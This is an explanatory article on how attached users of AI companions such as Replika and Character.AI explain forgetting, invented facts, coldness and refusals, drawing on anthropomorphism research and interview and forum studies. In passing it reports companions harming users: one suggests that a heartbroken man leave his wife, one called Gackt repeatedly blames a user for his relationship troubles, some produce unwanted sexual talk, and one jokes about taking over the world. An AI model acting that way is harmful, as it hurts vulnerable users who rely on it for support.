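# How emotionally attached users interpret and explain AI failures

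## What goes wrong in an AI companion, and how users' explanations are studied

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person treats as a friend, partner or confidant. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI sell chatbots for this purpose, and many people make a companion out of a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Companions fail in the same ways as other chatbots. They lose facts the user supplied, make up others, contradict themselves, change their manner overnight or break off with a refusal. But their users have a relationship at stake, and often explain a failure as they would a person's behaviour. A user who takes an error for a bad mood may not realise there is an error to report.

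Suppose a woman tells her AI companion in March that her father has died, and they talk about it for several evenings. In June the companion asks what she is planning for him on Father's Day. The language model that writes the replies keeps nothing from one reply to the next. Each time she sends a message, the program gives the model standing instructions, some stored notes about her, the latest stretch of conversation and her new message, and the model produces a likely continuation. By June, the March conversation no longer fits in that text, and the program either never saved a note of the death or left it out this time. Given text that mentions June and a father, the model produces a question that commonly follows such words.

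She might explain it differently. She may feel hurt and decide that the companion was never really listening. She may think that he is just like that, bad with dates and scatterbrained all week, or that the company has cut his memory to save money. The example is invented, but real users talk in similar ways. Danisan (2026) interviewed twelve users of ChatGPT and Character.AI for a master's thesis, *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*. One compared a lapse to "my sister forgetting it's my birthday", another spoke to the bot as they would to "a human with dementia", and a third called it "just a robot".

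### The parts of a companion

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text. It writes by predicting which words typically go together, as Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, explains in a glossary on Replika. It produces true sentences, false sentences and sentences about feelings in the same way. Replika's maker says on a help page that the chatbot may claim to be sentient because its training favours replies that feel realistic. "It's not lying," the company adds, but what it produces may have no basis in fact.

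The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Operators measure it in tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of a word in English. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists a window of 27,000 tokens for free users of ChatGPT but room for only about 12 pages of their own text, because instructions, personality settings, stored memories and the model's internal working share the space. With the fast "instant" models, paying customers get 54,000 tokens on the Plus plan and 128,000 on Pro, according to *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan*, a September 2026 guide by the software vendor AI Toolbox. Services built around fictional characters start lower. Storychat offers 8,000 tokens free and 64,000 on its most expensive plan, and users can pay to raise the limit further. Xoul.AI's documentation page *Memory & Context* lists about 12,000 for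 free users and 32,000 on the top plan.

Twelve thousand tokens is about 9,000 words, which a user and companion exchanging a couple of thousand words an evening would exceed within a week. So a user who suspects the company of rationing memory is right about the rationing, though not always about the motive. A bigger context window does not fully solve the problem. In *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*, Straight Arrow News reports several years of findings that models get worse at finding and connecting details as a conversation grows, even when the details are still inside the window.

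The usual remedy is stored memory, which consists of notes that the program keeps outside the context window and puts back in when they seem relevant. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, wrote a note only on a strong cue, such as an explicit request to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws notes from past conversations, and in 2026 it rebuilt the system around that process. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that factual recall on the company's own tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, which still leaves about one failure in six. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that memory does not retain every detail and that the software does not search past chats for every response. Replika stores memory in layers, only some of which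 the user can see in a memory tab. The company promises that the app will ["usually"](#) remember the friends and family a user mentions.

That hedge, on Replika's page about profile information, leaves room for a case like the dead father.

Notes can also be wrong. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code and prompts of twelve open-source companion and assistant projects. One companion app, Miru, stores the model's impressions from the dialogue, so it can treat a mistaken guess about the user as an established fact weeks later. A memory component called Ombre Brain uses a formula to score each memory for importance, emotional intensity and frequency of recall, and archives those whose score decays, even if the user would have wanted to keep them.

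Persona instructions set the chatbot's character, including its name, its manner and its relation to the user. They are ordinary text in the context window, along with everything else. They sometimes make a folk explanation more accurate than it sounds. Miru's prompt presents a long absence as a possible sign of coldness, and while the app runs, a variable for the companion's mood shifts as the absence grows. A user who comes back after a week and calls the companion moody would be loosely describing the value of that variable.

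A safety filter is any check, instruction or rerouting that stops or changes a reply the operator judges unsafe. Feng and colleagues found that whether a limit holds depends on where the developer put it. Program code reliably blocks a message under the conditions it specifies, but an instruction in the prompt works only as long as the model follows it. Filters also catch harmless requests, as OpenAI acknowledges for its biology and cybersecurity safeguards in *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from December 2026.

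A model update alters or replaces the language model behind a companion, while the name, notes and chat history may stay the same. In December 2026 OpenAI was moving free users to a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and when a paying user reaches a usage limit, another model may continue the conversation. Replika's operator attributes the strangeness users notice after an update to new conversation data, and advises them to keep chatting and rating replies until the companion feels familiar again.

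| What the user meets | Part that usually produces it | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Context window, stored memory | The earlier talk has dropped out of the window, and no note of it went back in |
| Invented facts | Language model, sometimes stored memory | The model writes a plausible continuation, true or not, or repeats a wrong note |
| Contradiction | Context window, language model | The earlier statement is outside the window, or inside a long one where the model fails to use it |
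| Sudden coldness | Model update or switch, safety filter | A different model continues the same persona in another tone, or a filter substitutes a guarded reply |
| Unwanted sexual talk | Persona instructions and language model, with a weak or missing filter | A romantic persona or earlier chat makes sexual text a likely continuation, and nothing enforces the user's "no" |
| Refusal | Safety filter, training of the language model | A check stops the reply, or training has made declining the likely response |

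The causes of forgetting are the best documented, because operators describe them. The cause of unwanted sexual talk is partly conjecture. Feng and colleagues mention earlier research that found harassment in companion conversations, but they don't trace it to a component. Their own evidence concerns unwanted contact. In some projects a user's refusal triggers an enforced pause, while in others it is only passed to the model as a request. Sexual content probably follows the same pattern.

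Users cannot tell from a reply alone what caused it. A curt answer may come from an update, a usage limit or a filter. It may also be chance, because chatbots commonly choose among likely words with some randomness.

### Who attached users are

In psychology, "attachment" first meant the bond between infant and caregiver, which John Bowlby described in 1969. Researchers later extended the term to adult love and then, as Danisan recounts, to chatbots that people turn to for comfort in distress. An attached user has a lasting emotional bond with a particular AI companion and would feel its loss. Someone who would be just as happy confiding in a different chatbot is not attached in this sense, even if they like the service.

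When the woman in the example decides that her companion was not listening, she makes an attribution, which means she assigns a cause, and perhaps blame, for one event. A folk theory is a broader, informal explanation of how the system works and why it acts as it does, such as the belief that the companion forgets things whenever the servers are busy. A user who holds such a theory can draw an attribution from it the next time something goes wrong. Both attributions and folk theories may involve anthropomorphism, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines as attributing human-like properties to non-human entities. The paper distinguishes agency, such as planning and self-control ("he ignored me on purpose"), from experience, such as pain and pleasure ("he's hurt"). Blaming the company need not involve attributing either to the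 companion, because the intentions in that explanation belong to actual people.

Figures on how common AI companionship is measure use rather than attachment, so estimating the number of attached users from them would be guesswork. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion. It also reports that Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024, though that total doesn't show how many still use the app. A journalist's estimate in Scientific American puts the number of people talking with fictional AI companions in the hundreds of millions.

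There is also no typical attached user. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people who had used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week over at least a month. The Replika users averaged 39 years of age and the ChatGPT users 32, and a little over two-fifths of each group were women. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women between 19 and 37 who had all built or modified their own companions. Nine of them described the companion as a romantic partner. The two samples probably differ because the teams looked for participants in different places.

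### What each kind of study can show

The great advantage of forum posts is that no researcher prompted them. They preserve what users wrote on the day of an update, in their own words, along with replies from other users who corrected or encouraged them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of companion communities, found strong anthropomorphism and intense grief occurring together. The posts don't show which leads to the other, or how many users feel either. The public radio station KALW (2025) counted 81,000 members in a Replika forum on Reddit. That is about one in 370 of the app's 30 million users, and many forum members only read. Committed users and upset users write the most, while those who notice a lapse and carry on without posting are missing from the data.

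Some people who would never join a forum write app reviews. But reviewers are addressing other customers and the seller, which probably makes them more likely to blame the company. One Replika reviewer in Apple's App Store complains that the companion is "censored" in intimate conversation, speculates about the company's politics, and in a later addition calls its memory "not perfect yet". The same person might have described these problems differently to a friend. Reviews also seldom show whether the writer is emotionally attached to the companion.

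In an interview, the researcher can ask what a participant meant by a word. One of Danisan's participants first said "annoyed" and, on reflection, added disappointment and a little sadness. The drawback is a small group of volunteers. Danisan wrote to more than 30 very active Reddit users, one of whom posted the message as a possible scam and received over 660 upvotes. Twelve people eventually completed interviews, including some ChatGPT users who described their use as mainly practical. Danisan reports that participants consistently interpreted the lapses as forgetting, but Danisan had already described them that way in the invitation, which asked about an AI companion "forgetting important conversations", and in the interview questions.

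Surveys give every participant the same questions, so researchers can compare groups and look for traits that tend to occur together. Manoli and colleagues used a survey to compare Replika users with ChatGPT users, and added 30 interviews to learn the reasons for the answers. They recruited through social media and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, so their percentages apply to heavy users who volunteer. A survey with fixed answers will also miss any folk theory its designers did not think of.

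Experiments are the best way to show that an explanation changes what someone does. Researchers randomly assign participants to different failures, or to different accounts of the same failure, then compare their trust or forgiveness. Most of these participants are new to the chatbot and talk with it for minutes. Attachment takes longer to form. Danisan cites a twelve-week study of Replika users by Skjuve and colleagues (2022), in which closeness developed gradually. Researchers can randomise whether a chatbot apologises, but not whether a participant has a long relationship with it. An effect found among new users could be weaker or reversed in attached users.

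Self-reports cannot show whether a user's explanation is correct. Danisan analysed what participants said had happened and left the technical cause open. Feng and colleagues inspected code but did not run it, and their study did not cover commercial systems without public code. Checking an explanation properly would require the conversation, the contents of the context window at that moment, the notes the program retrieved, and a record of which model and filters handled the reply. Users and outside researchers rarely have more than the conversation.

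## Why people explain a faulty machine as if it had a mind

A user who sees only the conversation has to explain a lapse using what she already knows, and she knows far more about people than about context windows. In *On seeing human*, the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) built a general theory of anthropomorphism partly on that imbalance. They wanted to know why people anthropomorphize at some times and not at others. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a driver who sometimes just starts the car and presses the pedal, but pets the dashboard and pleads when the car won't start, even though it is no more human than before.

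### What the three-factor theory predicts

The theory explains the variation by three factors: knowledge about humans, the need to predict and control, and the need for company.

People know themselves and other humans better than they know anything else, so they use that knowledge to reason about unfamiliar things, especially things that look or sound human. When a machine fails, users are therefore likely to explain it as a human failing ("he's tired", "he wasn't listening"), unless they have technical knowledge that comes to mind as easily.

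An AI companion also keeps its human features while it is failing. For example, a companion with no record of a death can still ask a warm, grammatical question about the dead man. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in patterns of language, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that knowing the other party is a computer may not be enough to prevent it. When people explain machines in human terms, they also bring in their prejudices about other people. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) report in *Who is responsible?* that journalists described Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as "manic" and "hysterical", and they link the use of such words for glitches to stereotypes about women.

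Psychologists call the need to predict and control one's surroundings effectance motivation. A machine that behaves as expected gives its owner nothing to work out. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz, 2010) gives the example of a car that lurches forward during braking and so seems to have a mind of its own, because intentions and desires best explain the behaviour of something that acts independently. This suggests that faults should make a machine seem more like it has a mind if they are erratic and matter to the user, and much less so if they recur in the same way every time. By this reasoning, a companion that forgets everything after a week would seem more mechanical than one that remembers the birthday of the user's dog but forgets her father's funeral. Companions with stored memory tend to forget in the second way, because they retrieve some notes and miss others.

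The need for company, or sociality motivation, has more to do with the person than the machine. Someone who wants company has a reason to see a mind in whatever is available, whether or not it works properly. This factor therefore predicts that such a user will already see a mind in the machine when it fails, and will explain the failure in terms of that mind. It doesn't predict that the failure will make the machine seem to have more of a mind.

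The needs for company and for control might also lead people to explain the same lapse differently. Waytz (2011), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, examined whether these needs lead people to see different kinds of mind, agency or experience. If they do, a user who mainly wants to know what her companion will do next might say "he's doing it on purpose", and one who mainly wants closeness might say "he's hurt", though this application to companions is conjecture.

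All three factors are probably strong in attached users, since the companion talks, its behaviour matters to them and they value its company. The theory therefore predicts that they will often explain its failures as if it had a mind. Because the factors occur together in these users, observing them cannot show which factor is responsible. That requires studies of machines that people are less attached to.

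### Whether malfunction makes a machine seem more minded

*Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports six studies that form the main test of the need to predict and control. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes each study in turn.

The first study in the series, a survey, is the most relevant to AI companions. People who reported that their computers malfunctioned more often also attributed more mental states to them. This is a correlation between two self-reports about the same computer, so it has several possible explanations. Malfunctions may have led people to think of the computer as having a mind, or people who already thought of it that way may have been quicker to notice malfunctions. Heavy use could also explain both reports, since someone who spends all day at a computer will see more crashes and may also feel more of a relationship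 with it.

Experiments can exclude those alternatives. In three of the studies, participants evaluated gadgets and robots, and attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones than to the predictable ones. Brain scans also showed that unpredictable machines produced more activity in regions people use to think about the minds of others. A further experiment found that wanting to predict a robot was enough to increase anthropomorphism, even when the robot itself stayed the same. All participants watched videos of the robot, and those who were paid for predicting what it would do anthropomorphised it more.

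The experiments manipulated unpredictability, though, which is different from malfunction. A gadget may be unpredictable by design. For example, Epley and Waytz have used Clocky in their research, an alarm clock on wheels that is designed to run away from its owner. The series therefore provides causal evidence about unpredictability but only correlational evidence about breakdown. Combining the two is reasonable because most breakdowns surprise people, but the experimental result would not cover a companion that fails in a familiar way.

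The fact that failures are unwelcome also seems to matter, separately from how unexpected they are. Waytz describes experiments by Morewedge (2009) in which people played games for money with an unknown partner. When they lost money or got an unfair share, they were more likely to conclude that the partner was an intentional agent and not a mindless computer. People look for explanations of bad outcomes more than good ones. If the same holds for AI companions, a hurtful reply would make a user think about the companion's intentions, while an equally improbable kind reply would not.

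Control also affects whether people explain an object as if it had a mind. Barrett and Johnson (2003) showed people marbles that moved under the pull of an electromagnet. Participants who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, but participants without control did so significantly more often. An attached user is like the participants without control, because the company controls the AI and she sees only its behavior.

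Waytz offers three mechanisms, which could work together, to explain why seeing a mind in something might help people make sense of it. First, attributing intentions turns scattered events into a pattern. For example, all but one of the people who watched Heider and Simmel's 1944 film of moving shapes described a human drama. Second, mental states carry information about what someone will do next. Third, people who lack knowledge of a thing can use themselves as a model for it. The last study in the series tested whether people benefit from seeing things this way. Participants watched short films of animated shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot, and wrote about two of them in human terms and the other two objectively. They felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms.

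This was a *feeling* of mastery, and Waytz says it is unclear whether anthropomorphism gives anyone actual control or only the illusion of it. A user who decides that her companion is moody in the evenings may feel that she understands him but be no better at preventing the next lapse. She may also stop looking for another explanation, though these experiments did not measure that. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* suggests that unpredictability encourages anthropomorphism, which in turn makes things seem more predictable.

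There is a decent case that failures instead make people stop seeing a mind in the machine. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, gave users the impression that it understood them, largely by turning their statements into questions. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whom Freire and colleagues discuss, argue that this impression quickly disappears with ELIZA but goes unchallenged with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues object that modern models can also become less accurate over a long conversation. If so, long-standing users should encounter many errors that might disillusion them.

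Perhaps the two predictions apply to different faults. Users might see more of a mind in a companion whose faults are erratic but humanlike, such as forgetting birthdays, contradicting itself or becoming distant, because it still resembles a person. They might see less of a mind after a fault no human could commit, such as repeating one sentence forty times or lapsing into computer code. The studies of gadgets can't settle this, because a device like an alarm clock doesn't fail in humanlike ways.

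### Social habits, and who gets the blame

Waytz thinks something has to trigger anthropomorphism, and disagrees with David Hume, who called it a universal tendency. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Youngme Moon, who studied people's behaviour with computers from the 1990s, found that very little is needed to trigger it. In one of the best-known experiments from this work, people used a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when a different computer did, much as people soften their opinion of a colleague to his face. Stedtler and Leventi note that Nass and Moon also observed other social habits, including gender stereotyping, and that people were not always aware of them.

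Nass and Moon attributed people's social responses to computers to mindlessness, by which they meant inattention. Words on a screen, turn-taking and a familiar role such as tutor trigger social habits, which people follow without thinking about what they are dealing with. On this account, a user can scold a companion for not listening without believing it has a mind, and it would take other evidence to show whether the user does believe that. The account also predicts that people will respond to a faulty machine as they habitually respond to people who let them down, including in unfair ways.

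The self-serving bias is the tendency to take credit for success and blame someone else for failure. In *Are computers scapegoats?*, Moon and Nass (1998) tested whether people show this bias when working with computers. They varied whether the computer's text conveyed a personality similar to the participant's, and whether their work together turned out well or badly. Participants were less inclined to blame a similar computer for failure, and more willing to credit it for success, than a dissimilar one.

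Moon (2003), in *Don't Blame the Computer*, tested whether a shared history with a computer affects how people assign credit and blame. In two experiments on consumer decisions, people generally blamed the computer for bad outcomes and credited themselves for good ones. But participants who had earlier told the computer intimate things were significantly more willing to credit it for a good outcome and accept responsibility for a bad one.

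Moon's experiment is probably the most relevant of the older ones to attached users, who may have confided in a companion for years and often shaped its persona to suit themselves. If its result carries over to them, they will ask what they said wrong after a bad exchange. But her participants' disclosures took place within an experiment, and the effect may not keep growing with the length of a relationship. People can also plausibly take some responsibility for a bad consumer decision, because they helped make it. It is harder to see how a user could be at fault when a companion forgets her father's death, although she could still think, "I should have reminded him."

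### Excuses for broken robots and reasons for random answers

In 2001, Sherry Turkle and colleagues introduced about sixty children, aged five to thirteen, to two research robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kismet was a mechanical head with large eyes and a mobile face, and Cog was a humanoid torso with arms. Both broke down often. When Kismet failed to respond, children said that it was deaf, ill, asleep or shy, or that it did not like them. Few stopped relating to the robot because of the fault.

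A child who thinks Kismet is asleep or ill can see its failure as nothing to do with her, and can wait or look after it, but if she thinks Kismet doesn't like her, the same silence is a rejection. Brian Scassellati, who worked on Cog and was one of Turkle's co-authors, also showed some of the children how that robot worked, and they could still treat it as a companion afterwards. This suggests that technical knowledge does not always displace the human explanation. However, the children were on a single visit to robots designed to attract social responses, and Turkle's team was describing what it saw, without a comparison group who met a robot in working order.

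Adults will do much the same with less encouragement. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel reported an experiment in which ten students believed they were trying out a new form of counselling. Each explained a personal problem, then put at least ten questions to a counsellor in the next room, who answered only yes or no, following a sequence that Garfinkel's assistant had taken from a table of random numbers. After every answer, the student switched off the connection and recorded his thoughts about the advice.

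The students took the answers as advice. One of them, who was Jewish, asked whether he should keep dating a Gentile girl despite his father's unease, and was told no. He thought an outsider could perhaps see things he couldn't. Garfinkel noted that students resolved incongruous answers by crediting the counsellor with knowledge and intent. When a later answer contradicted an earlier one, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had meant something deeper by it. They also reinterpreted their own questions to fit the answers.

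Garfinkel's experiment shows that people can go on assuming someone is there despite contradictory answers, and that a listener can supply much of the coherence in a conversation. It is not evidence that people see minds in machines, because the students had been told there was a counsellor and it was sensible to look for his reasons. Chance also plays a part in a chatbot's replies, so some of the differences between one evening's replies and the next have no more reason behind them than the random answers Garfinkel's students received. An attached user who looks for a reason will probably find one, and it will probably be more plausible than the students' explanations, because a language model's answers are at least about the question.

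### Three weeks with Replika

Most of the studies so far used brief encounters with clocks, robots and desktop computers. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied something closer to companionship in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 who finished, 78 of them in the Replika group, filled in surveys at the start and after each week.

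The anthropomorphism scale had 22 items, including whether Replika could feel love or pain, make plans, and remember. Before they knew which task they would get, participants answered a standard loneliness questionnaire and three questions about whether they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company right now. The desire for company predicted how much they anthropomorphised Replika over the three weeks, with a rank correlation of 0.40 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Loneliness did not predict it, with a correlation of 0.03.

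Guingrich and Graziano distinguish loneliness from the motivation to connect, which splits the theory's third factor in two. Epley and colleagues (2008) had found that people who scored as lonelier on a questionnaire attributed more human traits to gadgets such as Clocky. According to Chicago Booth, people who were made to feel lonely in follow-up experiments saw more sympathy and considerateness in animals and were readier to believe in ghosts, angels or a god. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the motivation to connect, which chronically lonely people may have lost, matters more than loneliness itself. They cite a replication by Bartz and colleagues (2016), in which anxiety about attachment predicted anthropomorphism more strongly than loneliness did. If they are right, the users most likely to mistake a chatbot for a person are those who actively want someone to talk to, rather than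 the isolated users of the stereotype, and some of them may have plenty of friends.

The desire for company did not predict how much people anthropomorphised the word games, although some participants attributed mental states to the games, perhaps because they saw them as opponents. People who already believed that AI has agency anthropomorphised Replika more, which fits the theory's emphasis on prior knowledge.

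Less of this finding rests on randomisation than the title might suggest. The study randomly assigned people to use Replika, but it could not randomly assign a desire for company, so the correlation of 0.40 might reflect some other trait. The study also did not examine failures, and few participants seem to have become attached to Replika. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 people from the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey were still using it, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group who were still playing.

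### Whether a perceived mind attracts blame or deflects it

Seeing a mind in a faulty machine makes it possible to blame it, because it is hard to resent something that could not have acted differently. People should therefore blame a machine more when they see more of a mind in it, and several experiments on robots support this prediction. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites a study by Hinds and colleagues in which people blamed a humanlike robot for a failed task more than a machinelike one. In another, by Kim and Hinds, people gave a robot more of the blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even where its autonomy had not contributed to the result. Stedtler and Leventi add an experiment by Furlough and colleagues, in which participants blamed a robot about as much as they blamed environmental factors when it was described as non-autonomous,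 but almost as much as a human teammate when it was described as autonomous.

Other results go the opposite way. Stedtler and Leventi also report an experiment in which participants held partners *more* responsible the less agency they saw in them, whether the partner was a human, a robot or a computer. Guingrich and Graziano cite Young and Monroe (2019), who found that people who saw a more sophisticated mind in a self-driving vehicle were less likely to blame it for hitting a pedestrian. In *The mind in the machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put people in a driving simulator. Some drove themselves, some rode in a silent self-driving car, and some rode in the same car with the name Iris and a pleasant female voice. Iris's passengers trusted the car more. According to Chicago Booth, they also put comparatively little blame on the car, its engineer or its manufacturer after an accident that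 the researchers had programmed into the route.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "agency", which covers both freedom and competence. A robot that could have chosen otherwise is to blame for its failure, but if it is a capable planner, the failure was more likely caused by someone else or by bad luck. Passengers who trust their driver reason from competence in the same way.

How people explain a failure also depends on the kind of mind they see in the machine. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, participants played a repeated game for money with a human, a robot or a computer, then said whose decisions had led to a disappointing reward. Those who saw more agency in the robot were less inclined to name it as the cause, while those who saw more capacity for experience in it held it more responsible. Neither relation appeared for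 the computer. Users commonly attribute feelings to AI companions, so this hints that they would blame a companion more than a machine that seems merely clever, though the participants had no history with the robot.

How a failure looks also affects how people explain it. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) showed people a humanoid robot failing at tasks, seemingly from either lack of ability or lack of effort. People saw more agency in the robot, and blamed it more, when it seemed not to be trying. An AI companion that mixes up a date looks unable to do better, but a curt reply the day after three affectionate paragraphs looks like unwillingness, even if the cause is a different model or a usage limit.

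Stedtler and Leventi note that responsibility judgments between human collaborators depend on how intimate the relationship is, and that researchers assume the same holds between people and artificial agents. Moon's experiments give that assumption some support and suggest that closeness makes people more lenient. But people also expect more from those they are close to, and can be hurt by forgetfulness they would not mind in a stranger. An attached user might therefore blame her companion less than a new user would for getting a fact wrong, but more for replying coldly. In the Iris result, the leniency extended to the engineer and the manufacturer, so users who forgive a companion may not shift the blame to the company that runs it.

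## How attached users explain forgetting, odd replies and hurtful remarks

When a chatbot asks for something its user has already told it, the user usually says that it forgot. Eleven of the twelve people Danisan interviewed described at least one such lapse, and ten said that lapses annoyed or frustrated them. The reason users give for the forgetting shows more about what they think happened than the word "forgot" does, since people also say that a phone "forgot" a Wi-Fi password. A friend might forget a bereavement because he is exhausted or because he has stopped caring, and those reasons call for very different responses.

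Users of AI companions attribute everyday failures to at least six kinds of cause: the companion's inattention or fading interest, its passing mood, a lasting trait, the user's own mistake, the AI developing a mind, and a software fault. They also blame the company, mostly after updates and filtered replies. Researchers have documented some of these explanations much better than others, and one person may give several in a single interview.

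### Inattention and waning interest

A man told his Replika that his wife of twenty years had been unfaithful, and it asked him his name. He replied that he was heartbroken and felt it was not listening, and he demanded that it pretend to be human for once. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, found this exchange among 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated for research. The team lightly paraphrased users' messages to protect their privacy. The man's demand that it pretend showed he knew it was not human, yet he complained as people do about a distracted friend. He then pressed for concrete advice, and the Replika suggested, among other things, that leaving his wife might help him heal.

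His complaint came right after a reply that ignored what he had just written. Forgetting can prompt the same explanation. One of Danisan's participants said that losing personal details would hurt more than losing other information, because "it feels like it is not listening". The participant still confided in the chatbot afterwards, but in less detail.

Users may also accuse a chatbot of losing interest over time. A woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues treated a chatbot called Alaric as her romantic partner. She told Alaric that it seemed less invested in their relationship than before, and that it used to send her messages, gifts, flowers and poems. On another occasion, when it expressed care for her and promised to keep her updated, she replied that it sometimes didn't seem to care whether she came back. She did come back, and reproached it much as she might have a husband who had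 grown distant.

The poems could have stopped because earlier examples had dropped out of the context window, or because a different model had taken over the persona, but the conversation does not show which. She reached her explanation by comparing the companion with how it had behaved in the past, which a new user could not do.

Complaints like hers were rare in the donated conversations. Distress about the bond itself appeared in only two of the 114, although it came up 27 times in those two. Anger at a companion for failing to keep up its human role, as in the husband's case, appeared in eight. These counts do not show how often attached users feel this way, because many participants are unlikely to have been attached. The median chat history spanned about two and a half hours among the 63 participants whose files had usable dates.

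### Moods and personality

Danisan's review of earlier research states that users see inconsistent responses as moods rather than malfunctions. In support, it cites a 1956 essay by Horton and Wohl on audiences' one-sided relationships with radio and television performers, and the 2007 theory of anthropomorphism by Epley and colleagues. The claim is a reasonable prediction from theory, but both works appeared years before anyone sold an AI companion, so neither can contain observations of it.

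The closest documented cases come from *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025), a study of posts in a Replika forum on Reddit. Replika has at times mixed text prewritten by its staff with text from its language model, and the prewritten passages can sound stiff. When a companion starts to sound like this, some forum members describe it as "heavily drugged" and trade advice on helping it to "snap out". They are describing a temporary state with an outside cause, similar to a mood or an illness.

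Explanations such as tiredness give the user a reason to wait, or to try to coax the companion into a better mood. Either will often seem to work, since the next reply may be warmer by chance alone. A user who decides that her companion was tired and tries again later could easily take a warmer reply as confirmation.

Danisan reports that Skjuve and colleagues found some Replika users reframing the chatbot's limitations as personality traits. Users who see a limitation as a lasting trait have reason to adjust to it rather than wait patiently for it to pass. Danisan also cites a study of Replika by Ciriello and colleagues (2024) for the point that users play down inconsistencies to protect their emotional investment, and create personal explanations that preserve the sense of connection. That point is about why users explain failures away, not about personality, so the personality claim depends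 on Skjuve and colleagues. Danisan's summary of their work includes no example and no count of users, so the claim could describe a common habit or a few people's remarks.

One participant in Danisan's interviews responded to lapses with humour, along the lines of "oh, you're so silly". Another, who had started using a Character.AI chatbot after leaving a large family to live alone, talked to it as one would to a human with dementia. This participant had spent at least 30 hours talking with one bot and found it incredibly frustrating when it lost what they had built up. By the time of the interview, the participant expected lapses and corrected them as fast as possible with phrases such as "let me remind you".

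Dementia works quite well as a folk theory of a companion's forgetting, since it leads users to expect that lapses will recur, that reminders will help for a while and that blame is pointless. It is less accurate about which memories will be lost. People with dementia usually lose recent memories before old ones, whereas a conversation that outgrows the context window generally loses its oldest part first. A user who relied on the comparison might expect the companion to remember how they met, but that is among the first things lost unless the program has saved a note of it.

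Users also find traits they like in odd replies. Depounti and Natale (2025), in *Wild dreams and small routines*, interviewed twenty women in late 2023 who all opened the Replika app at least once a day. One, whom they call Sandra, had asked her Replika whether he wanted to take over the world. He said not until 2026, and that nothing would happen to her because she was his wife. Sandra said she liked his sense of humour very much. Another woman, Melissa, hears every morning about her Replika's job, which she knows is fictional and finds entertaining. Inventing facts is a standard failure of language models, but users who expect and enjoy an invention do not see it as a failure. The same messages might upset a user who believed the job was real.

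### The user's own mistake

In Moon's experiments, people who had confided in a computer accepted more responsibility for a bad outcome, which suggests that attached users will often blame themselves. There are few cases of this. The woman with the companion called Alaric told the chatbot she felt guilty for not making enough time for it, but she said this after it had expressed its support and admiration, so she was not explaining a failure.

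Some users do think they misunderstood the chatbot. One of Danisan's participants had expected its memory to work like a person's, and wished they had known from the start how limited it was. A member of the forum Rocha studied asked others not to berate their Replikas for messages that a filter had produced. Looking back, this member found the AI more insightful than expected and regretted not paying more attention.

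A chatbot can also hurt users by blaming them for their problems. Nguyen and colleagues describe a user who told a chatbot called Gackt about a troubled relationship. Gackt repeatedly blamed the difficulties on the user's emotional patterns and urged the user to change. The user objected to being blamed and denied being naive or needing rescue, but kept confiding in Gackt and asking for its advice. At one point the user suggested that they start dating.

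Self-blame may be more common than these cases suggest, because a user who thinks she explained something badly will probably just explain it again. She has no reason to post a complaint, and she may not mention it to an interviewer who asks about the chatbot's failures.

### Signs of an awakening mind

Unexpected replies can also make a companion seem more alive. Jessica, one of the women interviewed by Depounti and Natale, reasoned that her Replika must be at least "semi-sentient" because it gave responses she had not typed in herself. María had chosen some of her Replika's characteristics, but he also seemed to develop interests on his own, so she concluded that he had "a little mind of his own". A third woman, Taniyah, said her Replika felt sentient to her because of his responses, but also that he pretends to feel.

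Jessica's test is too easy to pass. A language model writes nearly every reply from scratch, so nearly every reply contains words the user did not type. María's evidence is only slightly stronger, because a model given a short description of a character will fill in plausible details. Both women were right that nobody had written those sentences for them, but they reasoned as if the sentences had to come from either a fixed script or a mind.

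Rocha found that smaller irregularities have a similar effect. Members of the Replika forum see humanness in typos, slang, exaggeration and jokes, and their companions feel most real to them when the writing is least standard. A typo in a companion's message suggests that someone is typing. Replika also picks up its user's style, including drawn-out words such as "yesssss" and capitals for emphasis, so some of what seems spontaneous may be imitation of the user.

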